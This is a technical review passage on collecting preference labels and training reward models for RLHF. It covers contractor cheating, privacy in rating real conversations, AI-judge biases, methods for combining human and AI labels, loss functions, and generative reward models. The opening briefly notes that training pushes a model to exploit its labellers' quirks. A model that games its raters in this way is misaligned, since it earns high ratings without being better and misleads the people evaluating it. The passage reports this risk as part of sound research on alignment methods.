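Using the same people to label a model's training data and to evaluate the model can hide problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this practice "perilous", because training encourages the model to exploit its labellers' quirks, and those labellers will then rate it highly.

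Whether an outlier filter is appropriate depends on what annotators disagree about. It is reasonable when they disagree about whether a program runs, because at least one of them is wrong. But if they disagree about tone, religion or how much risk a user should be allowed to take, the filter removes information that the developer may need later. Keeping every individual label with the dataset takes little storage and leaves the developer free to filter or not.

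### Contractors who let AI do the rating

Human labels are worth paying for only if people made them. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI in their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and saw internal documents, one of which described projects with more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that supervisors caught people using AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

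The people who look for cheating are contractors too. Their instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Signs of cheating include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell suspects which signs they noticed, since that would help the suspects hide their cheating. These rules avoid the known errors of detection software, but people's jobs then depend on a reviewer's impression, and an honest worker with a tidy style could look guilty.

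Contractors can also spoil the data without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices weaken the signal, while deliberately wrong ones train the reward model to prefer worse answers. The reports rely on a few anonymous accounts and give no rate for either behaviour, so they don't show how much of the data is affected.

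### Strangers reading users' conversations

When prompts come from real users, raters have to read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. The contractor doesn't see a username, but sometimes sees a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they live. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

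OpenAI said it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledged that this model can miss details. The instructions tell contractors to escalate any personal information they find, but by then they have already read it. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Consent is a separate matter from anonymity. InstructGPT's prompts came from customers on a test site, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. A person who worked with the Project Lily prompts doubted that ChatGPT's users imagine a contractor reading their chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users. Here that would be OpenAI, even if another firm employs the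 reviewers.

### Estimating how attentive a rater is

Instead of hiring strangers or a vendor, a developer can ask users to compare answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT sometimes does. Users know what they wanted, but they have no reason to choose carefully, and the developer cannot insert golden examples into their private conversations. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to estimate how careful each user is from the choices alone.

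They take the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Suppose that careful judges prefer model A's answers in a share μ of comparisons. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η, between 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for a careful judge. The chance that the user picks model A is then

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks model A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and a random clicker 50%. The method uses expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each person's η from their choices, updates the guess from those estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. The developer then keeps labels only from users above a chosen level of attentiveness. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the remaining labels.

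A user's choices alone cannot determine both η and μ. A user who picks model A 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ first. In their main analysis, they also assume that μ is the same for every user. The estimates also require a fair number of choices from each user. Over 25 comparisons, someone clicking at random will often pick model A 10 percentage points more or less than 50% of the time, which is enough to look half-attentive.

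The method would catch some of the behaviour that Cox describes. A contractor who clicks at random would score near 0, and so would one who deliberately picks the worse answer. But someone who asks a chatbot to choose would probably favour the stronger model reliably and pass as highly attentive.

Unusual tastes can also count as carelessness in the formula. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, a careful user who prefers short answers will pick the stronger model less often than most people do, and will be rated less careful as a result. The method also needs answers from two models, so a reward model trained on them may learn to favour one model's style, as happened with PRISM. Taking both answers from successive versions of the same model would reduce that risk but bring μ closer to one half, where careful and careless users make nearly the same choices.

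## Collecting judgements from AI models, and mixing them with human ones

Many developers now ask a language model, instead of a person, which of two answers is better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback because human data is hard to collect well, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest assistants is unknown.

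### How a model labels a pair

The labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues used consists of instructions, optional worked examples, the conversation with its two answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The next token should then be "1" or "2". They read off the probability of each token, rather than taking the one the model writes, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. This label pulls the reward model's score gap towards ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4 points, whereas a binary label keeps pushing the gap wider.

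The order of the answers can affect the model's verdict, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first, but 0.3 when B comes first. The average is 0.55, so the pair counts as nearly a tie. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), which concerns control tasks, not chat, discards any pair whose verdict changes with the order, which gives cleaner labels but loses the pairs that are close to a tie.

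A judge can also score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), separate scores agreed with human labels more often than pairwise verdicts averaged over both orders. However, two answers can get the same score, which leaves the pair without a label. *RM-Distiller* (2026) shows the model both answers together and instructs it to score each from 1 to 10 without letting the order affect its judgement. Developers still need to swap the answers to check whether the order changes the scores.

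The *RM-Distiller* prompt also forbids any explanation, although Lee and colleagues found that asking for one first usually helped. On summaries, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% with a short prompt to 78.0% with detailed instructions and an explanation. Worked examples had mixed effects: two raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but adding eight to the detailed instructions for summaries cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. A developer therefore has to test the prompt against some human labels for each task.

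When Lee and colleagues sampled several explanations for the same pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell. Disagreement among AI verdicts can still help to identify doubtful labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) collected three AI verdicts on each pair of grammar corrections. Where people had reached a consensus, unanimous AI verdicts matched it 77.4% of the time and split verdicts 57.9%. The check covered only 100 pairs.

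### Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) based its AI labels on a short list of written principles, which it called a constitution. In the first of two stages, the model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers using one of the principles and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose between them according to one of the principles. These choices became the harmlessness labels, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. Anthropic trained the reward model on both.

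For Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data, each crowdworker decided what "harmful" meant. With a constitution, the developer writes the standard down and can change it by editing a sentence and rerunning the labelling. But when a principle favours the less harmful answer, the model must still judge whether it is worse to give someone an ibuprofen dose or to withhold it. If it judges wrongly, it will probably make the same mistake on every similar pair. Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy beat one trained only by supervised fine-tuning, but that Anthropic didn't directly compare AI labels with human ones.

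UltraFeedback (2023) used written criteria to judge general quality. It collected four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of models, and GPT-4 rated every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lambert explains that developers turn the ratings into pairs by taking the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one. The rejected answer may therefore be almost as good as the chosen one or far worse.

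### Biases, the accuracy ceiling and licences

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three documented biases of AI judges, which tend to favour the answer that comes first, the longer answer, and answers from models similar to themselves. Swapping the order of the answers helps only with the first bias, because it doesn't change how long an answer is or which model wrote it.

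Length bias is hard to detect by comparing AI labels with human ones, because people often share it, as OpenAI's summary labellers did. Self-preference can arise even when one model wrote both answers. Xia and colleagues simulated it by biasing a judge towards the answer it would have been more likely to write. Using judges from several companies reduces self-preference but does not remove biases that the judges share.

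Smaller models are less accurate judges and are more affected by the order in which responses are shown. When judging summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a smaller version and 62.7% for the smallest, as measured by Lee and colleagues.

The judge's accuracy also limits what a reward model can learn from its labels. Random mistakes do limited damage because they average out in a large dataset, but consistent mistakes do not. If the judge always marks the longer answer as better, every extra label teaches that rule more firmly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to improve a reward model trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeatedly retraining it on the labels it fitted best, with no human help. After five rounds, its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data had risen only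 from 75.0% to 75.7%.

Licences can also prevent developers from using a model as a judge. Providers of commercial models often forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, so a developer has to check the terms before buying labels this way. Public datasets have their own terms. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged more than 40 public sources, using only those whose licences allowed redistribution, and recorded each source's terms.

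### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of human and AI labels. They trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy, and people judged the results.

| Training | Summaries: preferred to supervised model's | Helpful dialogue: preferred to supervised model's | Answers rated harmless |
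|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 64% |
| With human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| With AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

AI labels had a statistically significant advantage on harmlessness, but the differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not significant. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, when the other policy did not, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 summaries found no significant difference in quality.

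The human labels in this comparison were a fairly weak baseline. The dialogue labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose choices the company had hardly checked. The result therefore shows that a strong model could replace lightly checked crowdwork, but not that it could replace specialists. Lee and colleagues also compare their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with the 73–77% that OpenAI estimated for its human labels, but they measured the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which are probably easier.

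The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, people still preferred the resulting policy to the supervised one 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried using this small judge's scores as the reward, without training a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. A reward model learns from answers written before reinforcement learning starts, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes. A judge that scores each new answer avoids this, but the developer has to run it throughout training.

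### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that simply pooling the two can even do harm. They took a public preference dataset, treated its original labels as the trusted human ones, and kept them for only 5% of the pairs. Small reward models of varying quality labelled the rest. The table shows how accurately the final reward model predicted the trusted labels on unseen pairs.

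| AI labeller's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Frankel and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling helped when the AI labeller was fairly accurate. Once its agreement fell to 66%, its labels did more harm than good.

The correction uses the pairs that have both kinds of label to estimate how the AI labels mislead the training. Applying it in full removes their systematic error, but it also brings in the noise of a small sample. With plenty of AI labels, the best weight for the correction is

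a = B² ÷ (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI labels' systematic error, n is the number of trusted labels used in a training step, and S is the part of their noise that the AI labels cannot help to cancel. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight is 0.5 with 100 trusted labels and 0.9 with 900. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so the method adjusts the weight during training.

The labeller in the bottom row of the table was untrained, and its labels were no better than coin flips. Adding them with the correction still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Random labels contain no information about quality, so some of the gain in the other rows may also come from something other than the AI labeller's judgement.

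Xia and colleagues apply a similar correction to DPO. They calculate the training loss with the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of how much those labels distort it, taken from pairs that also have trusted labels. They tested the method on summarisation, using Claude Haiku in place of people and an AI judge they had deliberately biased towards long summaries. Haiku supplied trusted labels for 20% of the data and also compared the trained policy's summaries with reference summaries. It preferred the policy's summaries 74.6% of the time, up from 71.8% when the two kinds of label were simply mixed. Training with trusted labels for all the data gave 81.6%. The test shows that the method can partly recover one model's preferences from another's distorted labels, but not how well it recovers people's preferences.

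### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Another option is to use human labels where the AI has probably made a mistake. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and then calculated how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's chosen answer above the rejected one in each pair. A large gap means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right, while a small or negative gap makes the label doubtful. The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and has humans relabel the other doubtful pairs. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels most likely to be right, and the process repeats.

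Targeted human labels on 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on random pairs did little to improve accuracy. Assistants trained on the dialogue data showed a similar pattern. Their answers beat those of a supervised model 49.2% of the time with AI labels alone, 52.5% with random human corrections, 58.1% with targeted corrections and 55.7% with human labels throughout.

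Besides routing, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data, so that the AI labels would not outweigh it, and left out many uncertain AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the dialogue data after five rounds was 75.8% instead of 87.7%.

The savings may be smaller in practice, because the "human" labels came from the public datasets after a model had reversed 20 to 25% of them. Labels cleaned this way are easier for a model to predict than people's raw choices, so a team working with real annotators can expect more disagreement and may need more human labels.

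### Skywork-Reward-V2: from 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, a Chinese company, combined human labels, AI labels and targeted selection on a much larger scale. They started from 40 million public preference pairs, more than 99% of which included prompts or answers written by language models. The existing labels varied in quality, and adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model.

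The first stage covered roughly a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Each round then worked as follows:

1. People label some pairs. These *gold* labels serve as the test set.
2. The researchers train a reward model on *silver* labels from language models and test it on the gold pairs.
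3. For each gold pair, a search finds similar pairs in the unchecked pool, and finds more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several language models label the new pairs by voting, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The results become silver labels for the next round.

The third step retrieves eight similar pairs if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. For example, it retrieves four pairs when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.95. The silver data therefore grows fastest around pairs that the reward model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

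The second stage used no human labour. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. They consulted the judges only when the best first-stage model disagreed with the original label, which saved a lot of computing.

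These steps left 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals. An experimental reward model that also trained on reversed pairs from the discarded 14 million averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version.

### What the human labels added

To find out which steps mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of curation. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting reward model, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points to the score from filtering with language models alone.

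AI-only curation did better over a longer run, though it remained well behind human-guided curation. After eight rounds, the reward model's score had risen from 71.0 to 74.2 without human guidance and to 79.0 with it. When both versions also trained on reversed labels, the scores were 74.5 and 83.0. The judges in the first round were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest reasoning models of 2025 were too expensive to use at scale. Today's judges are much stronger, so the gap may now be smaller.

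A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The above, plus the AI-written description of the pair | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be explained this way.

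So the human labels that helped most were partly made by AI. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. To save time, language models often judged answers to objective questions before the annotators saw them. Liu and colleagues forbade annotators from relying entirely on a model, and still call the result "human annotation". NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could not use language models at all, and OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for secretly using them. The gains of 2.3 and 0.1 points compare people who have AI tools with AI working alone, so we can infer little from them about how people would do without such tools.

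The pipeline's annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They followed a guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority views.

### Choosing by task, cost and risk

The kind of task matters most. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold pairs using several methods and measured how often each reproduced the original label.

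| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

AI alone fell furthest behind people on subjective pairs, so human labels are most worth paying for on questions of tone or taste. The table probably overstates how well the combined methods perform, because people used AI tools to make the gold labels. For maths, code and factual questions, Liu and colleagues found that models with search and other tools were more efficient than people and usually cheaper. Few annotators can check a specialised proof, and a model that can run code can test whether it works.

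Human labels can be inexpensive if the developer chooses the pairs carefully. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on Skywork's data for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. For planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 gold labels or a mix of 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver labels and a million filtered pairs. The mix makes sense only if the AI labels are accurate enough to help, which the developer can check by having the AI judge label some of the gold pairs.

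Some mistakes do harm that far outweighs the price of a label. Lee and colleagues advise that in medicine, law and employment, trained human experts following strict policies should set the standard. An AI judge could still sort pairs of responses about combining ibuprofen with paracetamol, but a pharmacist should decide the difficult ones and check a sample of the rest.

Privacy can be a reason to use AI labelling, since fewer strangers then read users' conversations. Xu and colleagues designed their method partly for companies that cannot show their data to an outside provider's staff. A model labels most of the pairs, and the company's own experts read only the doubtful ones.

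## Training a reward model that gives one score

Developers still build most single-score reward models much as OpenAI built the one for InstructGPT. Researchers have recently tried other loss functions, as well as reward models that write an assessment before giving a score.

### A language model with a new last layer

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 8,192 entries. In a reward model, the new last layer is a *linear head*, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

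The head computes the score from only the hidden state of the answer's last token. Each token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last one can reflect the whole answer. Lambert gives code in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that finds the last token and skips the padding after it. Training adjusts the entire language model along with the head. If it adjusted only the head, the task would reduce to what Liu, Shi and Sun describe as logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

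The starting model also matters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) got better reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which already had chat training, than from its pretrained version or from Nemotron 4, which is almost five times as large.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, p. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

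p(A) ÷ [ p(A) + p(B) ]

An answer of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A network's output can be negative, so the reward model's score stands for the logarithm of the strength, and p = e^score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^score(A) gives

1 ÷ [ 1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)) ]

The predicted probability that a judge prefers one response to another is the logistic function σ of the first response's score minus the second's. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The usual loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice, −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

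Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Their strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, so the predicted chance of the judge's choice is 3.32 ÷ 4.81, or 0.690, and the loss is −ln(0.690) = 0.371. If the judge had picked the other answer, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 0.310 and the loss 1.171.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between a pair's two scores has a size of one minus the probability that the model gave to the label. That is 0.310 for the original label and 0.690 for the reversed one. For a pair that the model ranks in line with its label by a gap of 5 points, it is only 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Some of these will be pairs that the judge labelled wrongly, and those with the widest gaps have the largest gradients.

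When judges rank more than two answers, as InstructGPT's did, the loss can average over the pairs from each prompt, so that a prompt with nine ranked answers doesn't count 36 times as much as a prompt with two. The Starling reward models instead used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer overall, then of the best one left, and so on. If three answers score 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.571 × 0.599, or 0.342. With two answers, Plackett–Luce is the same as Bradley–Terry.

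### Scores from different prompts

The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both scores in the example would change neither. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives a bedtime story 6 points and an answer about ibuprofen −2, those scores do not show that the story is the better answer.

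Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer therefore can't select good examples for fine-tuning by keeping every answer above a fixed score, but can keep the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem in a similar way. In one common method, the policy generates four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the average score of the other three answers from each answer's score. Any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt then cancels out.

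### Margins, scaling and regression

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, equal to how strongly the judge preferred the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the plain loss by that strength instead, which has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference several times. The table gives the losses for answers scored 1.2 and 0.4, with strengths from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

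| Judge's preference | Plain loss | With margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, for the higher-scoring answer | 0.371 | 0.798 | 0.371 |
| Strong, for the higher-scoring answer | 0.371 | 2.305 | 1.113 |
| Slight, for the lower-scoring answer | 1.171 | 1.953 | 1.171 |
| Strong, for the lower-scoring answer | 1.171 | 3.822 | 3.513 |

The two methods differ more in the force they put on the scores than in their losses. With a margin, the force from one pair cannot exceed 1. For a strong preference, it is 0.90 when the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.98 when it doesn't, so correctly ranked pairs get almost as much weight as mistakes. Under the scaled loss, the two forces are 0.93 and 2.07, so these serious mistakes get more than twice as much weight. Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to reduce the effect of labelling errors, since judges make most of them on pairs that differ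 only slightly.

Regression needs a rating for each answer instead of a choice between two. The reward model learns to predict the rating, and the loss is the squared error. If annotators rated two answers 3 and 2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model scored them 1.2 and 0.4, the squared errors would be 3.24 and 2.56, an average of 2.90, and training would raise both scores. Scores of 3.2 and 2.4 would reduce the average to 0.10, but the Bradley–Terry loss would still be 0.371 because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 0.8 in both cases. Regression therefore gives each score a fixed meaning. A 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can filter answers with the same cutoff for every prompt.

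Ratings are too coarse to capture some preferences. When HelpSteer2 annotators gave two answers the same helpfulness rating, they still agreed on which one they preferred in 45.5% of cases.

### The matched comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference

Earlier comparisons of regression with Bradley–Terry used a different dataset for each method, so a better result could have come from better data. Wang and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Three to five people rated each answer, then said which of the two was better and by how much. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

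| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with margin | 93.0% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry did about equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. Training with regression first and then scaled Bradley–Terry did best. The gain seems to come from the new preference labels and not just the second round of training, because a second round on pairs derived from the old ratings reached only 92.9%. The reverse order gave 92.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry scores, which ran from about −35 to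 5, were a poor starting point for predicting ratings from 0 to 4.

These differences are small, and on 3,000 pairs, chance alone can easily shift an accuracy near 93% by half a point. The researchers also chose among several saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which tends to inflate the results. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the best score in the table fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. The gain from scaling did not clearly carry over to DPO, where policies trained with the plain, margin and scaled versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests.

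Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared reward models that different teams had built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model trained with the plain loss had the best average score across seven benchmarks, ahead of every version with a modified loss. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

Cleaning the labels made about as much difference as changing the loss. Filtering raised agreement among the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 in weighted kappa. The same comparison is missing for HelpSteer3-Preference, whose labels went through nearly the same filters. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every annotator's label instead of the three closest lowered it to 92.3%. These results support filtering for general quality, but RewardBench doesn't test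 whether the model still reflects the preferences of the annotators whose labels were removed.

### Training settings

NVIDIA published its settings for both datasets. A node here is a machine with eight H100 processors.

| | Bradley–Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference | Regression on HelpSteer2 | Bradley–Terry on HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes over the data) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 128 |
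| Learning rates tried | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Maximum length | not stated | not stated | 4,096 tokens |
| Computing, in node-hours | 8 | 24 | 4 to 30 |

Lambert recommends training for a single epoch. On HelpSteer2-Preference, where one epoch is only 53 updates, a second epoch sharply raised the loss on unseen pairs and lowered the RewardBench score. This may be because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores widens, so a model can keep reducing it by exaggerating its scores for pairs it has already seen. In regression, each answer has a fixed target score, so overshooting it raises the loss.

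With so few updates, the final version of the model isn't always the best. HelpSteer2-Preference saved its models every ten updates and compared the versions with the lowest loss on unseen pairs. The maximum length has to cover both the conversation and the answer. If a program cuts off the end of a long answer to fit, the head computes its score from a point partway through the answer.

### Reward models that write before they score

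A *generative reward model* keeps the layer that predicts tokens. It writes an assessment of the answers, and a program extracts the score or verdict from the text. A language model prompted to act as an AI judge does the same, but developers also train a generative reward model to judge well.

Training a model to imitate people's explanations worked poorly at first. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators' reasons and then a verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A version that gave only the verdict scored 90.0%, still below every model in the matched comparison. However, the dataset was small, and the annotators' reasons had no fixed format.

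Reinforcement learning gave better results. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, and the algorithm rewards those whose verdict matches the judge's label, much as training on maths problems rewards answers that match known solutions. No one has to write example explanations, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's explanations are sound.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used this approach for DeepSeek-GRM. The model works as follows:

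1. It reads the prompt and one or more answers and writes principles for judging them.
2. It writes a critique of each answer based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

In one test, GPT-4o wrote principles for difficult chat questions, but they did not improve its accuracy, which was 75.9% with them and 76.1% without. Using only principles that had led to correct scores raised it to 77.8%. The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles. They first fine-tuned it on its own assessments, leaving out the wrong ones and any question it always got right. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an assessment earned 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

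The model's assessments vary from one run to the next, so a developer can run it several times and add up the scores. Over 32 runs, an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320, so answers that would tie on a ten-point scale can get different totals. A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, gives the same score each time, so running it again doesn't help. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also shuffle the answers between runs to offset any bias toward answers in a particular position, and train a second, scalar reward model to pick out the more reliable assessments.

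*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the reward model first classify the question as chat or reasoning. For a chat question, the model writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the answers against them. For maths, code or other reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. It then names the better answer. Some versions first learned from 8,700 assessments written by stronger models, while others started from a model already trained in reasoning. Both kinds were then trained with reinforcement learning on preference pairs.

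The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the wrong answer may be longer or better formatted than the right one. Most of its advantage was in reasoning, where it scored 91.8% on maths and 74.1% on code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%. On RMB, another benchmark, it scored 69.8%, slightly below the best scalar model's 70.5%. Size also mattered, as the two 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 69.2% and 73.9% over three benchmarks, below the 77.5% average of a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

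RM-R1 only picks the better of two answers, which makes it awkward to use in reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair among eight answers to one prompt takes 28 assessments, whereas a scalar model needs eight scores. DeepSeek-GRM avoids pairwise comparisons by scoring each answer.

### Accuracy against cost

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained generative and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same human labels. The best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, and the best Bradley–Terry model scored 82.4%. Both were trained on the multilingual part of the data. These scores are averages, and results differed greatly between subjects.

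| RM-Bench subject | Bradley–Terry | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2% | 77.2% |
| Maths | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| Code | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| Safety | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Average | 82.4% | 84.2% |

The generative model scored 9 points lower on chat but much higher on maths and code. Its higher average is therefore little help in deciding which model would be better for training a chat assistant, especially since programs can already check many maths and code answers.

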